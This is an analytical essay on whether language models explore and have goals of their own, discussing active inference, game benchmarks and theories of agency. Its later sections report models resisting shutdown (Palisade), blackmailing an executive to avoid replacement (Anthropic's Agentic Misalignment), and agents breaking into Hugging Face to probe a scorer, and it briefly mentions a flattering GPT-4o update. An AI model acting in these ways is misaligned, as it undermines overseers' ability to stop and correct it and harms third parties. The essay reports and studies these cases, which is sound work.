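The foundation's replays give some idea of how Astra did this. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for the game, recording where objects were and what each control did. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing one program to solve the maze, then others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a Python program to check its predictions against what it observed. This resembles the error checking described in active inference, although Astra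 had to write the checker itself.

EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores for Astra at the end of October. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

### Discovering rules in text

ARC-AGI-3 is an awkward test of exploration because it requires a language model to read pictures as grids of numbers and penalises every extra experiment. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems. In each of its 70 games, the whole screen is a short string of characters, usually on one line. The rules and goals are again hidden, but a player can experiment freely within a generous limit. Many games also have a "creative mode", a sandbox where the player can try things without using up moves.

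In one game, the player already knows that a certain object builds a bridge, but then meets a barrier three characters wide, and the bridge is too short. The player experiments in creative mode and discovers that standing on a "~" while building makes the bridge three times as long. The player then restarts the level, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses. Other games have stranger rules, such as lilies that grow only on the graves of roses.

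Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model, and the small Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Together, the models in the basic harness won only 9 of the 20 hardest games. For every game, at least one person won on the first attempt, but the players were mostly keen puzzle solvers, and some spent over an hour on a game. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between them mean little. The runs ended in August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

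The most informative result concerns an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It won 18 games under normal conditions, and 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy. Gemini could therefore play nearly all of these games, but it mostly couldn't find out how they worked. This is fairly good evidence that a model from early 2026 was weak where the theorists predicted.

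The same comparison also gives some evidence that Gemini experimented in order to learn. Once it had the rules, it almost stopped using creative mode, much as the mouse in the T-maze stops exploring after it has read the cue. A model that experimented out of habit would have continued. The prompt weakens this inference a little, because it tells the model that creative mode may be necessary for discovering the rules, and a model could follow that hint without estimating the value of anything.

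Battleday and colleagues also translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark. The image format can't explain the whole difference, because the five games came from the easier public set and the DiG-bench harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The March scores evidently measured several difficulties at once.

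More elaborate harnesses didn't help on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. One called Prime Agent, which had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better on those tiers than Opus 5 in the basic harness. The basic harness already preserved the models' memory, so perhaps the models still failed because they didn't think of the right experiment.

### Where the ability came from

The rise in scores has two possible explanations. Language models may have already learned to explore from text, which is full of people describing what they tried, and needed only enough memory and room to reason before they could do it. Or they may have learned to explore when developers began training them by reinforcement learning on tasks where they had to act. The second explanation supports the theorists' view much better, since it implies that the models had lacked experience of learning by acting.

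Some experiments directly support the first reading. Lampinen's networks learned strategies for experimenting from recordings alone. In 2024, before developers had made much use of training with tools, GPT-4 explored a bandit problem well in the right conditions. Changing only what the model could remember closed a large part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

But retained reasoning can't explain the whole rise, because scores also rose from 0.50% to 62.7% without it. Training through action is the obvious candidate for the rest. Battleday and colleagues speculate that the latest models can work out the rules of so many new games because developers now train them in a vast range of reinforcement-learning environments. If so, many short games would fall between examples the models encountered in training.

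The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

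A game doesn't test exploration if the player already knows its rules. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on genre-specific data, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the actual ones. If so, the model improved partly because it needed fewer experiments in familiar kinds of games, and a high score would overstate how well it explores unfamiliar ones.

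The second reading therefore seems more likely to explain most of the frontier models' improvement. The evidence is circumstantial, because model size, reasoning and training data all changed in the same months. A proper test would run the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness, on games its developers had never seen.

Even if the second reading is right, it supports only part of the theorists' case. It would show that practice in acting helps a language model learn to explore, but not that the model must score its options by expected free energy, because agents that maximise reward also seek useful information. None of these tests measures whether a model would explore a game it had not been told to win.

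### The theory's own systems

Active inference researchers have also built game-playing agents, and they emphasise how little experience the agents need. VERSES's best-known example is *AXIOM* (2025), which learns simple games from raw pixels without a neural network. It represents each image as a set of objects, using statistical models that add components when the existing ones don't fit, and it learns how the objects move and interact.

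The developers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps to learn each game in Gameworld 10k, a benchmark they had designed. They compared it with deep reinforcement learning systems, including DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and plans inside it. VERSES claimed that AXIOM scored up to 60% better than DreamerV3, used 97% less computing and learned 39 times faster. The *AXIOM* paper makes the more modest claim that the agent learns from fewer steps than its rivals and has at most about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

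The developers obtained these results on their own games, so an outside replication would make them more convincing. The results are plausible, because an agent that starts out expecting the world to consist of objects should learn a game about moving objects faster than one that has to discover objects first. But DreamerV3 isn't a language model, so the comparison isn't evidence about whether language models can explore.

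VERSES did compare another system, its commercial product Genius, with language models on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden colour code and gets feedback on how close each guess was. In December 2024, VERSES announced that Genius had outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview over 100 games (VERSES, 2024). A comparison with DeepSeek's R1 followed in early 2025.

| Opponent | Games Genius solved | Games the opponent solved | Opponent's total time | Opponent's total cost |
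|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100 of 100 | 71% | 12.5 hours | $263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 of 100 | 45% | 26 hours | $38.94 |

The o1-preview figures come from Best of AI's *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, "Mastermind"* (2024), a digest of the company's announcement. Genius needed just over five minutes for the whole set, on what VERSES described as a 2021 Apple Mac. The DeepSeek R1 comparison comes from VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, where the reported times don't quite match. At an average of 5 minutes 34 seconds per game, 100 games would take 9.3 hours, not the reported 26, so the average presumably leaves out some games.

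VERSES ran both tests and chose the opponents. The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Sees Genius Outperform OpenAI Model In Tech Challenge*, which VERSES sponsored, publicized the first result but did not replicate it.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Mastermind tests information gain, since a good guess is one whose feedback will rule out many codes, but it is easy for a computer. The standard version has four positions and six colours, which makes 1,296 possible codes, and Donald Knuth showed in 1977 that a simple procedure can always find the right one within five guesses. Any competent program should therefore get a perfect score. VERSES showed that two early reasoning models were slow, expensive and unreliable at this kind of deduction, which was probably true, but it would have needed to beat something like Knuth's procedure to show an advantage for active inference.

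ARC-AGI-3 would be a much better test. Its games ought to suit a system like AXIOM, because they take place on a small grid, involve objects that move and collide, and reward quick learning. Yet VERSES lists announcements about Mastermind, Atari games and robotics among its benchmark results, and none about ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize awarded the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition, the entries it described were language-model agents. Neither source includes an ARC-AGI-3 score for an active inference system, and VERSES closed its AI operations three months after the benchmark came out.

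Without such a score, we can only roughly compare how efficiently the two kinds of system learn. The best language-model agents are now very efficient, measured by the number of actions they take in a new game. In one public ARC-AGI-3 game, the human baseline is under five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth, and Astra typically needs fewer than the baseline. AXIOM's 10,000 steps are far more, but its games are of a different kind, and it starts with little more than the assumption that there are objects, whereas Astra starts with what it learned from an enormous amount of text and from its later training. People also bring years of experience to a new game, though they have read far less text.

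An agent that needs few actions can still be inefficient in other ways. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that electricity equivalent to a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Price is a poor measure of energy use, but the difference is large enough to give some support to Friston's complaint, in his debate with Summerfield, about how much energy conventional chips use.

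## Self-evidencing and having goals of one's own

In every game in the previous section, someone other than the player had decided that winning was good. A language model is no better off for solving a puzzle, whereas a bacterium that finds sugar lives longer. According to premise 4 of the theorists' argument, this difference matters because preferences really belong to a system only if they come from a stake in its own persistence. This condition is based on the idea of self-evidencing, in which a system acts and perceives so as to gather evidence for the model that it is, and so for its continued existence.

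### From low surprise to evidence for one's existence

In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy borrowed the term "self-evidencing" from Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who had used it for a common pattern of reasoning. In Hohwy's example, someone sees a footprint in the snow outside the window and concludes that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, which is also the evidence they would give a neighbour who asked why they believed there was a burglar. This circularity is harmless unless the neighbour suspects a hoax. Belief in the burglar can't settle that doubt, because it rests on the footprint.

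Hohwy thinks brains are in a similar position. A brain can't compare its model of the world with the world itself, only with the sensory input that the model is supposed to explain. When the model explains the input well, the input counts as evidence for the model.

The mathematics of this step is short. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model m is the probability it gives to an observation o, taking all the possible hidden causes into account. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the same number:

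surprise = −ln p(o | m) = −ln(model evidence)

Lowering surprise therefore raises model evidence. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so a system that lowers its free energy raises the lowest value its model evidence can have.

In the lawn example, the observer's model gave wet grass a probability of 0.26. A rival model for a drier climate, with a 0.02 prior probability of rain, would give wet grass a probability of 0.116. A wet morning therefore favours the observer's model by a factor of about 2.2, but that factor has nothing to do with whether the observer continues to exist.

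The connection is closer for an animal that regulates its temperature. Suppose its model gives each reading a 95% chance of falling in the healthy range, independently of the others. Ten healthy readings in a row have a probability of 0.60 under the model. If two particular readings fall outside the range and the other eight stay inside, the probability drops to 0.0017. By shivering or finding shade, the animal brings about the readings that its model predicts, and the evidence for the model stays high.

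Hohwy quotes Friston's version of the conclusion, which is that an agent with the least surprising input also has the strongest evidence that it exists, provided that the agent counts as a model of its surroundings. This condition matters because the calculation shows only that some observations support some model, not that the agent is that model. Treating the body as the model is reasonable for a warm-blooded animal, since a body that works at 37°C dies if its temperature readings stray too far from that for too long.

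Pre-training a language model also raises model evidence, because the training text becomes more probable under the model. But the text is evidence about how people write, and the weights stay on the disk whether the predictions are good or bad. Developers may well delete a model that predicts badly, so good prediction can affect whether the model survives, but only through the developers' decision.

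### A thin reading and a thick one

Theorists use "self-evidencing" in two senses. In the thin sense, a system is self-evidencing if someone can describe it as keeping itself in the states its model makes probable. In the thick sense, it must also act to stay in existence, and would fall apart if it stopped.

Hohwy is explicit that his version of self-evidencing is thin. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, he says that all self-organising systems are self-evidencing, whether conscious or not, and that self-evidencing isn't a function that some creatures evolved. In *The self-evidencing agent*, he compares the underlying principle to the principle of least action in physics. Like Ramstead, he holds that experiments can test only process theories, which are accounts of how a particular brain or machine carries out inference.

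The thick reading is common among people who want the concept to separate organisms from machines. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that fluent, responsive conversation used to come only from living bodies that had to maintain themselves. Language models produce the same signals without maintaining themselves, and she thinks this is why people keep treating them as agents even when they know better. She says that language models are highly intelligent but generate no goals, while the roundworm *C. elegans* generates its own goals with minimal intelligence.

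The two readings give different answers in the following cases:

| System | Thin reading | Thick reading |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | Partly: it keeps itself burning but can't respond when the wax runs low |
| Thermostat | Yes | No: it survives in a cold room |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |
| Server running a language model | Yes | No, apart from some protection of the hardware |
| Agentic system with a limited budget | Yes | Partly: it has to earn to keep running but doesn't make its own parts |

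The flame is a harder case than it looks because it helps to maintain the process it consists of. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax vaporises and burns, which supplies more heat. But the flame lacks adaptivity, a term from enactivism, the view that minds grow out of the way living things sustain themselves through their interactions with the world. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, an adaptive system detects when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to change direction. For example, a bacterium short of food swims towards sugar, but a flame short of wax does nothing to keep itself from going out.

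A thermostat has the opposite combination. It corrects departures from a target, but the target has nothing to do with its own survival. If someone sets it to 5°C instead of 20°C, it will keep the room at 5°C and last about as long.

A server has a boundary too, with requests arriving and responses leaving through its network connection. It also has something like adaptivity, since its fans speed up as the processor gets hot. But this regulation protects the hardware, and would work the same way if the processor were rendering a film. It has no connection to the language model's goals in a conversation.

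The last case is the most interesting for current AI. Suppose a company gives an agentic language-model system $20. The system costs $2 an hour to run and earns $5 for each translation a customer accepts, so it can run for ten hours without earning anything and needs a sale every two and a half hours to continue indefinitely. If it responds to a falling balance by putting aside unpaid work to look for customers, it has changed course to avoid running out of money, and in that limited sense it has to act to continue existing.

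A defender of the thick reading can rightly point out that the company could restart the system from the same files, whereas nobody can restart a starved bacterium. But if the company deleted the files when the money ran out, the system's end would be as permanent as the bacterium's. It seems odd that a change in deletion policy would make the system's goals its own.

The defender could also say that the system makes none of its own parts. People build its processors and generate its electricity, while a bacterium builds its own membrane and the machinery that builds the membrane. Requiring a system to make its own parts excludes every language model in use, including the one with a budget.

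The argument therefore faces a dilemma. On the thin reading, self-evidencing describes language models as well as it describes a thermostat, so it can't show that they lack anything. On the thick reading, language models do lack self-evidencing, but because of the biological requirement that a system must make itself. The argument then needs a reason why a system must make its own parts to have goals, and the mathematics of surprise doesn't provide one.

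Hohwy's restriction to self-organising systems doesn't avoid this problem. If "self-organising" excludes anything assembled in a factory, the term already includes part of the thick reading. If it doesn't, a neural network whose weights settle into useful patterns during training may qualify as self-organising.

Hohwy's own conclusions are also hard to reconcile with the demand for a living body. He uses self-evidencing to argue that the mind is shut off behind its sensory boundary, and that the theory somewhat weakens claims that cognition is embodied or enactive. His forthcoming book puts more weight on agents being "self-supervised", or able to perceive, decide and act without labelled training data or other outside guidance. Pre-training, the stage of language model training that the theorists criticise as passive, needs no labels. Reinforcement-learning post-training, where the model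 does act, depends on scores that someone else has arranged. The requirement to do without outside guidance therefore counts against a different stage of training from the complaint about passivity, although base models still fall well short of Hohwy's full standard because they don't decide or act on their own.

### Where the boundary comes from

The thin reading requires saying where a system ends, and active inference uses the Markov blanket to do this. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term covers two quite different things.

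The original kind of Markov blanket, which they call a Pearl blanket after Judea Pearl, belongs to a statistical model. Suppose a model of a lawn has four variables: rain, the hose, wet grass and wet shoes. Rain and the hose both wet the grass, and the grass wets the shoes. The Markov blanket of "rain" is the grass and the hose, because once someone knows whether the grass is wet and whether the hose was on, the shoes provide no more information about the rain. The grass and the hose are not a physical boundary around the rain. If the modeller adds a rain gauge, it becomes part of the blanket, although the weather hasn't changed.

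The other kind, which they call a Friston blanket, is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell's membrane. Bruineberg and his co-authors think Friston blankets can support philosophical conclusions about where a mind or a living thing ends. But such conclusions need extra metaphysical premises, which the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not justify. Proponents can either keep to the uncontroversial mathematics, which settles very little, or openly defend the extra premises.

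The problem is acute for language models because one could draw a Markov blanket around a processor, a server, the data centre, a single conversation, or a coding agent together with the files it edits. Each choice gives a different "self" and a different account of what would count as its survival. A bacterium's membrane at least gives biologists a reason to prefer one boundary over the others.

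In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy dispute Bruineberg's view of Markov blankets. A realist could reply that a model can pick out real structure even though people chose its variables. Contour lines on a map, for example, indicate a real slope even though there are no lines on the hillside. A blanket might likewise correspond to a real bottleneck through which a cell and its surroundings influence each other. That seems right for cells, but it helps less with a language model in a data centre, where there are many real bottlenecks and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over another.

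### Whether minimising free energy makes a living thing

Enactivists accept that living things have a stake in their own existence, but deny that the free energy principle explains it. A living cell is a network of processes that produces its own components and, by doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. A system can stay within a limited range of states without doing any of that.

*The Problem of Meaning*, which defends the free energy principle, concedes part of this. Two pendulums that fall into step can be modelled as inferring each other's hidden states, and so can a Watt governor, the device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. The paper calls this "mere" active inference. It reserves "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by their expected free energy and can therefore change their relation to their environment. Its main example is a simulated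 bacterium that learned in this way to swim towards food.

The simulation shows that the theory can describe more than passive stability. It doesn't resolve the objection about self-production, because the simulated bacterium never had to build a membrane. Programmers supplied its boundary, much as engineers supply the boundary of a server.

The paper also discusses two criticisms that are more technical. The first is that organisms have histories that take them into entirely new regimes, as when an embryo develops or a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, whereas a system that returns to a steady state forgets its history. The second is that the mathematics of the principle applies only when a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically, while an agent is supposed to be the more active of the two.

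In reply to the point about history, *The Problem of Meaning* suggests that adaptive systems may be metastable, meaning they keep approaching stable patterns without settling into any of them. Their past could then continue to shape what they do. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to build the formal models that would show this. On the wider dispute, it proposes that active inference supply the formal tools and enactivism the account of why anything matters to an organism.

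This is a reasonable research programme, but it considerably weakens the case against language models. If the theory needs enactivism to explain why anything matters to a system, then the claim that nothing matters to a language model also depends on enactivism. A reader can accept all the mathematics of free energy and still reject that claim.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave, whose doctoral supervisor was Andy Clark, thinks the free energy principle should be replaced by a different idea. In her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she argues that organisms are special because the structures that channel their energy also depend on that energy. A cell's membrane, for example, directs the flow of the nutrients that the cell needs to rebuild the membrane. In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (July 2026), she said that people can build a machine one part at a time, leaving it unfinished in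 between, but can't build an organism this way. She concludes that deliberately building an organism is almost impossible, and that the only way may be to start with a primitive cell and wait billions of years.

Nave explains well how a server differs from a bacterium. Someone can switch the server off for a month and find it unchanged. But drawing a conclusion about agency or intelligence from this difference requires assuming that only something that constantly rebuilds itself can have either. People who find that assumption obvious tend to start from organisms, while those who find it arbitrary tend to start from what a system can do.

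### Three conditions for agency

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; published in a philosophy journal in 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply this tradition to language models. Barandiaran and Almendros start from an idea shared by many definitions of agency, that a system does something by itself according to goals or norms. They draw three conditions from it, which they regard as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

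- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- Normativity: its own activity determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the cell, the cell's needs make sugar good and poisons bad, and the bacterium steers accordingly. Interactional asymmetry is missing when a nurse washes and feeds a patient, because the nurse is serving the patient's goals but the patient isn't acting.

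Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail on individuality, because people build and maintain them and the hardware is unaffected by what it processes. They say the models also fail on normativity, because developers set the loss function and nothing is at risk for the model if it does badly. They count interactional asymmetry as only a partial failure. A chatbot responds only when prompted, but its own output feeds back into what it does next, and memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect.

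One observation that Barandiaran and Almendros use to support their argument is out of date. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but in a tool loop a failed test can prompt it instead. The previous section described GPT-6 Astra writing a program to check its own predictions. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the standard of success still came from outside the model. That objection is about where norms come from, though, and a model's ability to notice errors has no bearing on it.

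They also leave more room for artificial agents than their verdict suggests. They don't require metabolism for agency, because a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes papers, which in turn sustains her identity as a philosopher. Her reasons for revising a paragraph come more from that identity than from hunger.

An agentic system that keeps notes from one task to the next might develop something similar. For example, it might record that it checks its sources carefully, read this note at the start of each task, check carefully as a result, and then add new examples to the note. The habit would then help to sustain itself. This is a minimal kind of identity, and a user could delete the file, but it is hard to say exactly what it lacks without again requiring a living body.

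van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, show that one can set a demanding threshold without that demand. For them, an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They require an agent's goals and actions to depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on what it is able to do and on its surroundings. Its actions and goals must in turn change these factors.

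They thought the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that combining them with a lasting memory and laboratory tools might eventually produce one. A system like the note-keeping one above is at least a step in that direction. Wilson and colleagues' three criteria, from the earlier section on choosing actions, are even more permissive, since they concern whether a system acts on its desires, regardless of how it got them.

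### Borrowed goals

One can state the normativity condition as an argument without mentioning free energy or biology. An agent's goals must originate with the agent, but a language model's goals come from its training text, developers and users. A language model therefore has only borrowed goals, and even a clever system is a tool if all its goals are borrowed.

One reply is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution made them want food, warmth and company, and parents and teachers gave them many other goals. If goals that came from outside a person weren't that person's own, nobody would have goals of their own.

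The defender can answer that evolution has no purposes, so an animal's goals can't really be evolution's, whereas a developer trains a model to do something the developer wants. Sheepdogs are a problem for this answer. Farmers bred them to herd because farmers wanted their sheep herded, but a collie that rounds up children in a garden without being asked plainly has a goal of its own.

The defender may reply that the dog also gets hungry, and that herding is part of a life that matters to the dog, possibly because it can feel. That could be true, but the original argument was about where goals come from. With this reply, the defender goes back to the thick reading or to questions about feeling that the original argument can't settle.

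Another reply is that a goal's origin may not affect what the system does. Two coding agents with identical weights would open the same files and run the same tests, even if a developer deliberately trained one and the other arose by a very unlikely accident. Anyone working with them or predicting their behavior could ignore their histories.

Where a goal came from can still be a useful clue, because it often indicates what will happen when circumstances change. A goal that exists only in a prompt should disappear when someone rewrites the prompt, while one that training has built into the weights may persist against instructions, much as the collie keeps herding when its owner doesn't want it to. Experiments can examine this difference.

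### Experiments on shutdown

If language models had a stake in their own persistence, one might expect them to resist being switched off, and in some experiments they have. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had models work through a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model had enough access to disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

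The models' resistance to shutdown can be explained without self-preservation. A model told to solve all the problems can't solve the last one on a machine that has shut down, so it needs the machine on to finish its task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They thought that the instructions to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown conflicted, and that the prompt didn't make clear which had priority. When they told the models to allow the shutdown even if it left problems unsolved, the resistance disappeared.

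Palisade then repeated the work with clearer instructions and newer models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some models still interfered with shutdown, in up to 97% of runs, despite an instruction not to. Ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the rates varied greatly depending on how much the prompt emphasised the instruction, whether it suggested self-preservation, and whether the instruction was in the developer's part of the prompt or the user's.

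In a more dramatic scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction in that version, so the models could equally have been protecting that goal or themselves. Some models still blackmailed him when Anthropic removed the conflict and left only the threat of replacement.

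This is harder to attribute to an unfinished task. But the situation is contrived and resembles a thriller, with the means of escape in the inbox, and a model trained on many thrillers may continue the plot. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it had stated that the situation was real than when it had stated that it was a test. This counts somewhat against the idea that it was just acting out a story, though what a model writes about its situation isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

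These results are only a loose test of premise 4. Resistance doesn't show that a model has a stake of its own, because almost any unfinished task gives a system a reason to keep running. A lack of resistance wouldn't show that a system has no goals either, since people sometimes give their lives for things they care about more. The most informative test would give the model clear permission to stop once it has finished its work and has no goal at risk. If it still tried to keep running, and did so across many wordings of the prompt, the task it was given would no longer explain its behaviour. For now, Palisade's results suggest that the models have no stake of their own, because their resistance depends on how the prompt is worded, unlike a bacterium's need for sugar.

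### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' actions and recorded reasoning. In an August report, METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

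On this account, the scorer mattered to the agents because they were in an evaluation that other people had set up, not because they were trying to stay alive or escape. This is a very clear case of a borrowed goal, and it fits the theorists' view that such systems have no stake in their own existence.

The agents' behaviour fits much less well with the idea that borrowed goals leave a system passive, because they went looking for information that nobody had given them, in a place where they had no permission to be. An employee who broke into another firm's offices to find out how her performance review worked would not be excused on the grounds that her manager had set the goal. METR's judgement concerns motive, which is always somewhat uncertain when investigators have to infer it from records, and finding out how a scorer works is presumably useful for getting a high score. But even if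 the agents' curiosity served that goal, so does the curiosity of the T-maze mouse, which reads the cue on its way to the cheese.

The theorists can consistently say that these agents were dangerous but had no goals of their own, in the thick sense. However, the lack of such goals doesn't let them predict that a system will stay within the task it was given. That prediction depends more on how strongly the system pursues a goal, and what it will do to find out how to reach it, than on whether the goal is its own.

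## Language models as active inference systems with an open loop

Active inference, the theory behind the case against language models, can also support a much more favourable view of them. In *Predictive Minds*, which appeared in November 2023, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued that language models are already active inference systems, but unusual ones with one connection missing. The paper responds partly to *Generating meaning*, in which Pezzulo and his co-authors treated learning by acting and learning from text as fundamentally different. Kulveit and colleagues thought this difference "may mostly disappear in the near future" because developers would supply the missing connection.

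### Text as sensation and output as action

On their account, a language model perceives through training, with text as its sensory input, and its outputs are the active states of its Markov blanket. Suppose a chatbot tells someone how to fix a dripping tap, and the person follows the advice and reports on a forum that it worked. A later model that trains on the forum receives as input a report of a change that the chatbot's output caused in the world.

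This return path takes a year or so, runs through several people and ends in a different set of weights. A sprinkler on a timer similarly wets the lawn but cannot detect whether the grass is wet. A moisture sensor would close the loop. Passivity is then a matter of degree, since a language model's loop gets tighter as feedback returns sooner, as successive models share more of their weights, and as more of the training data comes from the model's own interactions.

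In the 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan objected that the loop already closes whenever a model writes, because each token the model produces becomes part of the text it reads before producing the next. Kulveit largely accepted this but compared it to a short-term memory that never gets stored. A model's deepest abstractions come from pre-training, which has no loop. He speculated that it would be hard for a model to learn causality properly if the loop came only at the end.

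This guess is close to premise 2, and the networks that learned from recordings how to experiment are evidence against a strong version of it. But Kulveit also had in mind a specific mistake a model can make after inventing an expert. The invention becomes part of its context and looks like any other input, so the model can treat it as evidence, as the model in the two-door example did with its own guess. *Predictive Minds* compares this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that someone else is causing their movements, and suggests separating the model's text from the user's. Chat formats now mark whose turn it is, but this only helps if the model has learned to treat its own statements as weaker evidence.

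### What prediction alone can teach

The paper's boldest prediction is that if minimising prediction error is enough for a brain to build a rich model of the world, it should also be enough for a base language model with sufficient capacity, because language reflects the world. Kulveit and colleagues call this "obvious in hindsight", so the evidence that already existed in 2023 gives it only modest support. In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello games. The network learned to represent the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

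The same view explains why language models make things up. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, with the speaker, year and place changing every few minutes. On hearing that a woman drew her sword, the listener would have to consider whether she was in a medieval battle, a fantasy novel or a video game. Fictional worlds would seem about as real to this person as the actual one.

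More recent evidence suggests that language models do have world models, but that these are unreliable where an agent needs them most. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a strategy game in which an agent faced six rivals. The agent played in the simulated game, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the model didn't have the rivals' orders, plans appeared more successful in the simulation than they were in the real game. Models also accumulated errors over successive steps and incorrectly predicted the effects of actions nobody had taken.

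A critic of passive training would expect that last failure. However, fine-tuned models made far fewer such errors once they received the other players' actions. Their difficulty therefore seems to have come more from having to guess what six opponents would do, which is hard for anyone, than from failing to understand what an order does.

### Three routes to a closed loop

Kulveit and colleagues knew that chatbots could already search the web and that developers trained them on human feedback. They counted these as minimal versions of the loop, because what happened after a model's release still didn't feed into its later training. They expected commercial pressure to change this in one of three ways:

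1. A model's outputs end up in the training data of the next generation, for instance because people publish them online.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses updating the weights directly.

The publishing route operated almost by default. In the interview, Kulveit said that models from other companies often took themselves for ChatGPT, presumably because so much text about chatbots was about that one, and that developers tried to train the habit away. This shows that text about a model's behaviour reaches later models. But a model that learns from another company's chatbot isn't learning from its own behaviour, so this doesn't close its own loop. The same is true when developers deliberately train one model on another's output, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it fine-tuned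 several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

Developers have also used the conversation route, and it went badly wrong at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users' reactions to a deployed model had changed its successor's behaviour within a few months at most.

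The closest approach to continuous learning came from a narrower product, the model in Cursor's programming software that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the company trained it by repeatedly releasing a new version, recording which suggestions people accepted, and updating the weights. Collecting the data for one step took about two hours. These updates are much more frequent than yearly ones, though still a long way from how a brain learns while it acts.

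Most feedback current systems receive still falls outside the three routes. It comes from tool loops or from reinforcement learning on tasks that developers set before release.

| Where the feedback acts | What comes back | Typical delay | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the context | Tool results and users' replies | Seconds to minutes | The text the model reads next |
| Training before release | Test results and scores | Within a training run | The weights |
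| Use after release | Ratings and accepted suggestions | Hours to months | The weights of the next version |
| Between generations | Published text | About a year | The weights of a new model |

Developers seldom publish how much of their training data falls into each row of the table. The prediction that they would tighten the loop for commercial reasons was clearly right, but mostly for the upper half of the table. The feedback from deployment that Kulveit and colleagues considered decisive has grown more slowly.

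### A loop closed with reward

*Predictive Minds* also forecasts that closing the loop would make models more agentic, and that they would learn to change the world to match their predictions. This drive would come from minimising prediction error alone, even if no one tried to make the models more like agents.

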